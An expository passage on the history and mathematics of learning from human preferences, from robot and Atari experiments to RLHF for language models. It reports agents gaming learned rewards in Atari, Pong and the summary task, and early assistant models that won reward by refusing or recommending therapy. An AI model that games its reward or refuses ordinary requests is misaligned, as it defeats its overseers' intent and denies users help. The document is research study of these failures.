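APRIL's calculations assumed an infallible expert, and the assumption failed when the researchers tried the method on a real robot. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Interactive Robot Education* and its companion paper, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, both from 2013, describe a revised method and an experiment in which the researchers themselves were the judges. A small wheeled robot with a camera had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. After each run, the judge triggered the robot's front sensors to signal "better" or its back sensors to signal "worse".

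In all five repetitions, five comparisons were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the goal. The weights of positions on the way to the goal first rose and then fell, as the doorway's did. In one repetition, the judge made a mistake at the third comparison. The state "nothing in sight" then received the highest weight of all 16 states, and the policy got worse, but it recovered after the next comparison.

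The revised method includes a model of such mistakes. Let z be the difference between the true utilities of runs A and B. If z is larger than some threshold δ, in either direction, the judge always picks the better run. Below the threshold, her chance of picking it falls in a straight line, down to one half when z is 0. The program does not know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to a chosen maximum M as equally likely, separately for each comparison. Averaging over these values gives, for differences smaller than M,

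P(A over B) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|))

If M is 1, the judge picks the better run about 95% of the time when the difference is 0.6, and 67% of the time when it is 0.1. In the example above, the doctor's choice of treatment 2 therefore raises the probability that toxicity matters more to her from 50% to 95%, rather than proving it. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this model allows no mistakes when the difference is larger than M. A single such mistake would permanently rule out the true utility function, so M has to be larger than any difference the judge might get wrong.

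In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues used the same model on several simulated tasks and on the Nao, a humanoid robot that had to learn target positions such as a raised hand. They did not specify who judged the Nao.

| Task | Comparisons | Judge | Information about movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with 25 cells | 30 | program | 1,000 recorded transitions |
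| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | program | 33,000 recorded transitions |
| Riding a bicycle | 15 | program | simulator |
| Nao, 13 states | 10 | not specified | 1,000 recorded transitions |
| Nao, 20 states | 24 | not specified | 1,000 recorded transitions |

A transition here is a state, an action and the state that followed. The program needed few comparisons partly because it had this information and partly because of how the researchers described the runs. They described the pole with nine features, one of which was close to the balanced position, so the program had little to discover. They blamed the slower result in the grid world on its description, which recorded the time spent in each cell but not which cells were neighbours.

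In the grid world, they also varied how error-prone the simulated judge was and how error-prone the program assumed it to be. The same judge made more mistakes when the program underestimated its reliability. A program that gives little weight to each answer learns slowly and keeps showing poor runs, whose utilities are so close together that the judge confuses them more often. However, the simulated judge followed the program's own model of mistakes, so the experiment does not establish that people behave this way. In a 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour noted that most research in the field has used simulated users and that little is known about how well they match real ones.

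### Learning from runs nobody has judged

The French methods used few comparisons, but they needed either many trial runs between questions or a set of transitions collected beforehand. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) combined utility estimation with an algorithm that learns from the agent's own experience as it arrives. The algorithm is *model-free*, meaning that it neither knows nor estimates how likely an action is to lead to each new state.

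They gave each state a utility, a weighted sum of the state's features, and made the utility of a trajectory the discounted sum over its states. A state's utility can then serve as its reward. In each round the agent:

1. estimates the weights from all the comparisons so far;
2. uses the resulting rewards to improve its policy;
3. produces ten new trajectories;
4. asks the judge whether the new trajectory with the highest estimated utility is better than the best one so far.

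The judge sees only one of the ten new trajectories, but the agent learns from all of them, because the estimated utility assigns a reward to every state they contain. The agent also keeps the transitions from earlier rounds and recalculates their rewards whenever the weights change. Wirth and colleagues call the estimate a utility instead of a reward because it keeps changing.

To improve the policy, the agent first estimates Q(s, a), the total utility it can expect after taking action a in state s. It then changes the probabilities of its actions:

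new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × e^((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

V(s) is a baseline for the state, so actions with a high Q become more likely. The algorithm sets η to keep the new policy within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old one. If the policy changed faster, it would soon produce nearly identical trajectories, and comparing them would reveal little.

Wirth and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. The judge was a program that compared total rewards. In the grid world from *Programming by Feedback*, their method did better than the French method with the same number of comparisons. The clearest improvement was on the *acrobot*, a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip up to a target height. After 15 rounds, with 16 comparisons and 150 trajectories, the median policy needed about 211 steps, compared with about 385 for an earlier algorithm by Wirth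 and Fürnkranz under the same conditions. Because a random policy rarely reaches the target within the 500 steps allowed, the researchers made sure that every run produced a usable comparison in the first three rounds.

They also compared ways of estimating the weights. A simple linear program, which penalises a violated preference twice as heavily as it rewards a satisfied one, took less than a tenth of a second. Bayesian versions, which also measure how uncertain the weights are, took 80 to 150 seconds and were not consistently better.

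The new method asked about the trajectory that looked best, without calculating what the answer might reveal, so Wirth and colleagues concluded that elaborate ways of choosing questions may be unnecessary. Their evidence is only suggestive, because their method also differed from the French one in how it estimated utility and improved the policy. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues found no thorough comparison of ways to choose questions.

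### What a single number can represent

In the acrobot experiment, 16 answers were enough to score 150 trajectories, which shows the main benefit of a utility function. Old answers also stay useful, because a judgement that one finished trajectory is better than another does not depend on the current policy. Every later estimate can use that judgement, whereas the German group's policy iteration needs new comparisons for every new policy.

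A utility function, however, cannot represent incomparable trajectories. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* lets the judge answer that a run is "neither better nor worse", but the program records this as a tie. If a doctor gives this answer because she cannot compare two treatments, the program wrongly records them as equally good.

A weighted sum excludes some complete rankings too. Suppose a doctor prefers a treatment with toxicity 1 and tumour size 1 to one with toxicity 0 and tumour size 2, and also to one with toxicity 2 and tumour size 0. She can compare all three consistently, but every weighted sum of toxicity and tumour size gives the first treatment the average of the other two scores, so it can never score higher than both. Wirth and colleagues' 2016 method reduced this problem by describing states with more features, 300 for the acrobot and 700 for a pendulum task, which let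 the utility of a state follow a curve.

Adding up utilities over states also ignores the order of events, unless the states record it. If only the time spent in each state counts, a robot bee that pollinates the tulips first looks the same as one that pollinates them last.

A fixed utility also cannot represent a judge who changes her mind. The 2014 method lets her reliability vary between comparisons, partly to allow for this, but it still fits one utility function to all her answers and counts old and new ones equally. If her preferences change, her earlier answers look like mistakes. When the estimated weights shift, the program cannot easily distinguish better information about a stable preference from a wrong answer or a new preference.

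All these methods also relied on people to choose the features, or at least a way of clustering the robot's readings. Neural networks can learn their own features, but they need more comparisons. Akrour estimated in 2024 that methods based on deep networks required at least 500, and called this an unrealistic amount of feedback.

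## Reward models for deep reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, which made it practical to collect the many comparisons a neural network needs. The network learned from people's choices to predict a reward for every step the agent took. Such a network is called a *reward model*.

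### The training loop

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and a person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons so far, and the agent trains on its new predictions.

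The judge may also answer that two clips are equally good or that she cannot compare them. The program keeps the ties but discards the pairs she cannot compare, so the data contain no record of incomparability, which was central to the 2012 framework.

The loop is Akrour's, but his experts compared whole runs instead of short clips. With clips, people gave about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments, in less than ten times as many hours, according to the longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The two clips in a pair almost never began in the same state, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm for that case. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already used comparisons of short clips in 2012, but they needed a simulator that could start in any state, and they never tested their method with real people.

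A neural network replaced the French group's weighted sum of features. Its input was either a robot's sensor readings or the last four frames of a video game. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read only one or two sentences about the task.

### The loss for one pair of clips

The reward model predicts a reward r̂ for each step, and the sum over a clip plays the part of the clip's utility in the Bradley–Terry model:

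P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sum of r̂ in A − sum of r̂ in B)))

Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

loss = −μ(A) · ln P(A over B) − μ(B) · ln P(B over A)

If the judge chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If she called it a tie, both are ½. The total loss is the sum of the losses from all comparisons.

Suppose we want a one-legged robot to learn a backflip. In clip A it leans back and takes off, and in clip B it stands still. Real clips have 15 to 60 steps, but these have three. The untrained reward model predicts rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for clip A and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for clip B, so the sums are 0.6 and 1.6. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is then 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. She prefers A, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If she had preferred B, the loss would have been 0.31.

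To reduce the loss, training raises the predictions for A and lowers those for B. If each prediction moves by 0.3, the sums become 1.5 and 0.7, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. This comparison raises the predictions for all three steps of clip A equally, because it doesn't show whether the judge liked the lean or the take-off. Separating their effects requires other clips in which one occurs without the other.

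Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry model, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the original model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward between two clips grows, but a bored contractor can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. With the change, the predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so no single wrong answer can produce a loss above 3.

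They also trained several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. To choose pairs for comparison, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those for which the models' predictions varied most. This criterion is much cruder than Akrour's expected utility of selection, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

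### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They also had to remove other clues to the reward. Restarting a simulation whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling matters, so they removed such restarts, and they covered the score in the Atari games with a black patch.

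Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using 700 human comparisons per task, and the agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Each task's result comes from a single run with human judges, and on two of the tasks the judge was one of the researchers. When a program that knew the true reward answered 1,400 comparisons instead, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

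The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved on most games, but they ranged from better to much worse than agents trained on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

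Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. According to the longer version of the paper, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons further would therefore have saved little money.

The method is meant to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made the comparisons for these behaviours themselves and assessed the results by eye.

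They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Comparing single frames instead of clips made each answer much less informative. Very short clips saved no time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. When the researchers replaced comparisons with exact scores for each clip, the method worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though scores ought to carry more information. This was probably because the scores varied so widely in size that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

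### Why the judge has to stay

A reward model can fail if it learns only from comparisons made at the start of training. In a test of this in Pong, where a program that knew the true score acted as the judge, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. Early clips show only unskilled play, so the reward model learns only the part of the goal that such play can reveal. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that were not in those clips, where the reward model's predictions may be wrong.

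Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, showed that a reward model can fail in this way even after full training. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training both together in any of the nine games, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated. Learning from comparisons was meant to avoid this kind of reward hacking. When judges kept giving feedback during training, they could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, provided the fault was visible in a 1.7-second clip, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting reward hacking.

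Expert demonstrations were added mainly to help agents that explored too little to produce useful clips for people to compare. An expert first played each game, and the agent imitated the recordings before it learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. This combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and the recordings typically halved the human time needed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

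In most of these runs, a program answered the questions. Agents trained on answers from human contractors did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be making progress, and the agent then got stuck repeating those moves. The same kind of preference helped in Enduro.

### Fewer comparisons

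*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons in two ways. Its agent first explores without human feedback, earning an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. The agent also reuses all its past experience. Christiano's agents learned only from recent experience, because old rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* recalculates these rewards after each change, as Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had done with a linear utility in 2016.

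On three simulated running and walking tasks, the learning algorithm did as well with 1,400 comparisons made by a program as it did with the true reward. With the same number of comparisons, a new implementation of Christiano's method did worse than its own baseline. When the researchers made the comparisons themselves, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900. A two-legged robot trained on the official reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, but it learned to use both from 200 human comparisons.

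| Source | Task | Comparisons | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 8 simulated robot tasks | 700 | mostly contractors | close to training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | 7 Atari games | 5,500 | contractors | better than the true score in some games, worse in others |
| Christiano and colleagues | backflip | 900 | researchers | learned |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 Atari games, with recordings | up to 6,800 | mostly a program | better than imitation in 7 games |
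| Lee and colleagues | 3 running and walking tasks | 1,400 | program | equal to training on the true reward |
| Lee and colleagues | backflip | 50 | researchers | learned |

Simulated judges that never err are unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes judges with human weaknesses. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls *B-Pref* the first benchmark for consistent evaluation in the field. One of its judges gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one declares ties, and one skips a pair if both clips are bad. PEBBLE and Christiano's method performed well with ties and skipped questions, but often did badly when some answers were wrong. Results with perfect simulated judges, including PEBBLE's 1,400, are therefore probably better than the methods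 would achieve with people.

B-Pref also made it possible to compare ways of choosing questions, which Wirth and colleagues had found lacking in 2017. On a four-legged walking task, the best method was to ask about pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, even though more of the answers were ties. However, this method brought no extra gain on easier tasks in the PEBBLE experiments, and Ibarz and colleagues had found no benefit over random questions in Atari.

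Since then, researchers have tried to hand most of the judging to vision-language models, which process both images and text. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model of this kind to compare clips and passes only the uncertain pairs to a more reliable but more expensive judge. Across several robotic manipulation tasks, this reduced the number of answers needed from that judge by up to 80% while matching or beating earlier methods. The small model also learns from the judge's answers and applies what it learns to new tasks, which brought the total reduction to 90%. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge and tries to predict which pairs the model will be able to tell apart, to avoid asking about the others.

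Work on physical robots also uses other signals. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's interventions as preferences, because a person who takes over from a robot arm shows that she prefers her own action to the robot's. The paper tests the method on three manipulation tasks with a real arm.

The number of comparisons needed now depends mostly on how hard the task is and who judges. For a simple new movement in simulation, 50 to 200 human answers can be enough. Matching a good hand-written reward on a standard walking task has taken about 700 to 1,400, and Atari games have taken several thousand. Akrour's 2024 estimate of at least 500 for deep networks fits the standard tasks but not the simplest movements. If the 80% saving applied to a task that needs 1,400 answers, it would then need 280. These figures exclude the agent's own practice, which takes longer on a real robot than in a simulator.

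### Summed reward or regret

A clip stops partway through a trajectory, so it doesn't show how things turned out. Christiano's formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in it were.

One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first shows the car driving towards the wall and ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so the first has the higher summed reward, although most people would presumably choose the second.

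Knox and colleagues propose *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

regret(clip) = sum over steps of [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

V\*(s) is the return that the best policy can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a first and following the best policy from then on. The probability of preferring A is the Bradley–Terry formula with minus the regret as the utility. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is the value of its first state minus the sum of its rewards and the value of its last state. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1:

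| Clip | Value of first state | Rewards in clip | Value of last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

On summed reward, the judge should prefer the doomed car 73% of the time. On regret, she should practically never prefer it.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, because both sums rise by the same amount. But the robot now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. This problem comes from the missing zero point of the Bradley–Terry scale, and it does no harm if all runs have the same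 length. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers often fix the length, as Christiano's group did.

In a test of how people judge, online workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van earns 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty people gave 1,812 usable preferences between short clips. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The regret model fits better than summed reward, but neither predicts individual choices well.

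With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. Part of the data had been collected to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward. The network then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. If the estimates are exact, an agent that treats them as rewards will still choose the best actions, because those earn 0 and all others earn less. But the learned estimates have no fixed zero point, which can cause errors here too. If every step earns a little extra, the agent may gain by delaying the end of the task.

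The main objection to regret is that the judge has to know what the best action would have been. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid, and a judge who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will re-enter on the right. She prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A program that assumes she knows the grid will conclude that she values the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy propose the *bootstrapped return*, which is the summed reward plus the judge's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward that will follow. The program learns this estimate separately, so it can attribute her choice to a mistaken belief instead of a strange goal. They prove that under certain assumptions this method recovers the right reward function, even if people judge by summed reward alone.

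Marklund and Van Roy also cite Christiano's robot experiments as evidence that people look ahead, because the learned rewards anticipated later success. This evidence is weak, because Christiano and colleagues observed the anticipation in runs judged by a program that only added up rewards. The anticipation must therefore have come from the network.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also object that people may not know the best policy. They assume instead that a judge can roughly guess how the agent she is watching would continue. Their method trains the policy on clip comparisons without a reward model. In most of their tests, it beat three other methods that also use no reward model, and its lead grew as the tasks got longer.

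Another reply is that the way people judge can change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula. Showing people the regret or the summed reward of each clip, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices towards that measure. After training in one game, people applied the summed-reward rule in a new game but not the regret rule, probably because the regret rule was too tiring to use. Christiano's contractors were told to judge only what they could see in the clip, which may have brought their answers closer to his formula than those of Knox's workers, who were simply asked to choose.

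Regret and summed reward give the same preferences when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The choice between them therefore matters less for language models, where a comparison usually covers two complete answers to the same question. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice matters more when people judge unfinished reasoning, because they consider where each step is likely to lead.

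## From control tasks to language models

Christiano and several colleagues at OpenAI next applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), they trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise posts and articles. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were using the same method to train general assistants.

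A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. This already makes it a policy, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### The three-stage pipeline

The process starts from a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the internet. Such a model writes fluently but often doesn't do what the user wants. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages:

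1. Labellers write good responses to a sample of prompts, and the model trains to predict these demonstrations token by token.
2. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and labellers rank them. A reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. The model responds to further prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

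The first stage is optional, and some of the other projects skipped it.

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it doesn't have to learn English from the comparisons. The researchers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it with the 2017 loss, except that the model scores the whole response once instead of summing scores over steps, and the loss no longer accounts for people sometimes answering at random. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs to train on, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

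The usual algorithm for the third stage is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

### The KL penalty

The third stage does not maximise the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is zero if both are equally likely to write the response, and it grows as training makes the response more likely. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the objective is to maximise

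average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. To show why it was needed, they trained GPT-2 without it to write text that a classifier of product reviews would score as positive. The model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. When they added a bonus for varied output, the model still wrote gibberish with the same score.

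The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. It also discourages the policy from giving the same response every time. In the story tasks, where labellers judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give examples from a policy that had drifted much too far. It began one summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Suppose that a policy partway through training can summarise a post either in plain English (A) or in this style (B), and that the reward model wrongly gives B the higher score:

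| Summary | Score | ln(π / π_ref) | Penalty if β = 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A has the higher total, so training shifts probability from B to A. The 30 means the policy is about ten trillion times as likely as the reference model to write B, which in a summary of 40 tokens only requires each token to be about twice as likely. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and the average logarithm for their final policies was between 14 and 18. With the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, B would have the higher total, 2.4 to 1.92.

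The best possible policy gives every response the same total, because moving probability from one response to another then gains nothing. Setting the total to a constant and solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

The formula has the same form as the policy update that Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann used in 2016. Their update started from the previous round's policy, so over many rounds the policy could move any distance from where it began, whereas π_ref stays fixed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) later built on this formula.

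Researchers disagree about how strong the penalty should be. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its coefficient β to 0.001. The divergence in their experiments was typically below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary. They also found that for much of training the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. They reasoned that a small change in the policy raises the score in proportion to its size, but raises the divergence in proportion to the square of its size.

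A model can also lose abilities while staying close to the reference model. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β never fully reversed this, and it lowered the reward considerably. Ouyang and colleagues had more success adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

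### One response as one action

In the control tasks, the reward model scored every step, but for text it scores only the finished response. Ouyang and colleagues describe the task as a *bandit* problem, in which each choice brings an immediate reward and has no effect on the next choice. The model receives a prompt, gives a response and receives one reward, and the episode ends. If the whole response counts as one action, the reward doesn't have to be divided among several actions.

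The temporal credit assignment problem partly remains, because PPO still adjusts the probabilities of single tokens. A second network, the *value function*, predicts the final score from an unfinished response, which helps PPO estimate which tokens improved the score. The problem also arises in conversations. Bai and colleagues asked people to choose between two replies at every turn, so the judge, like the doctor who compares single doses, has to consider how each choice affects what comes later.

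Text removes some other difficulties of the control setting. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a preference cannot reflect different starting points. A language model can restart from any prompt as often as necessary, whereas the 2012 algorithm needed a special simulator for this. Nobody has to learn how actions change the state, because each new token is added to the text.

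The policy is also competent from the start. Christiano's first clips showed agents moving at random, whereas GPT-2 already wrote readable sentences, so even the earliest comparisons were about the quality of the writing. This is why it makes sense to keep the policy close to a fixed reference model, which would be undesirable for a robot that starts with random movements.

### Paid labellers and the summariser that copied

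Longer texts and broader tasks required more human work than the robot and Atari experiments:

| Study | Largest policy (parameters) | Human judgements | Labellers | Demonstrations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | 5,000 for a style, up to 60,000 for a summary task | freelancers through Scale AI | in some versions |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | yes |
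| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | rankings for 33,000 prompts | about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | yes |
| Bai and colleagues | 52 billion | about 162,000 comparisons | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | no |

Ziegler's labellers chose the best of four texts. In the style tasks, GPT-2 added about a sentence to excerpts from books. Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the same results. Labellers also preferred the sentiment model trained on human choices to one trained on the review classifier, an automatic substitute for human judgement, 77% of the time.

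The summaries were less successful, despite better scores. After the model was trained on 60,000 choices for each dataset, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences to the model for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

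The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each of two datasets and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Labellers who wanted to work fast could also check for copying at a glance. On the Reddit task, a labeller and a researcher chose the same summary 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random choice. The reward model had learned the labellers' choices, which did not match what the researchers wanted.

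Some of the trouble came from collecting new judgements continuously while the policy trained. This kept the reward model up to date, which helped with summaries. For 64% of posts and 65% of articles, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on 60,000 judgements of the original model's output. It made no difference in the style tasks. But a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on the bad answers. They recommended collecting judgements in large batches instead, and training on each batch before starting the next.

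Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice and took far more care over the labelling. They paid by the hour, trained each labeller, explained disagreements, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

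This time the largest model trained with human feedback copied no more than its counterpart trained without it. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had trained only on the users' summaries. Some of the improvement came from the feedback models' tendency to write longer summaries. With a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than without the correction.

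Some pairs remained incomparable despite careful labelling. In one post, a woman feared that shopping for a wedding dress would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. Someone who refuses to trade accuracy against coverage would call these two summaries incomparable, like the patients in the 2012 framework.

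### From summaries to assistants

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed into a test interface, from brainstorming to rewriting text. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine responses to each of another 33,000. Those rankings contain at least 200,000 pairs, ties included, although pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all pairs from each prompt in the same training step.

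Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour.

Many of the test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the preferences of the original 40 labellers, though the new ones came from the same companies.

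Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected two kinds of comparisons. In about 118,000, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In about 44,000 others, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour (*red-teaming*) and chose the *more harmful* reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training.

Choosing the worse reply let workers explore how badly the model could behave, but the data then contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. A model could get a high score just by refusing. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly corrected this.

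About once a week for five weeks, they also replaced the models that workers talked to, so that new comparisons covered the better replies of the latest policy. To test whether this helped, they trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first phase and another on the same number drawn equally from all phases. Workers clearly preferred the second. Collecting comparisons in repeated batches can therefore provide much of the benefit of the continuous feedback used in the Atari experiments.

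### Demonstrations and comparisons

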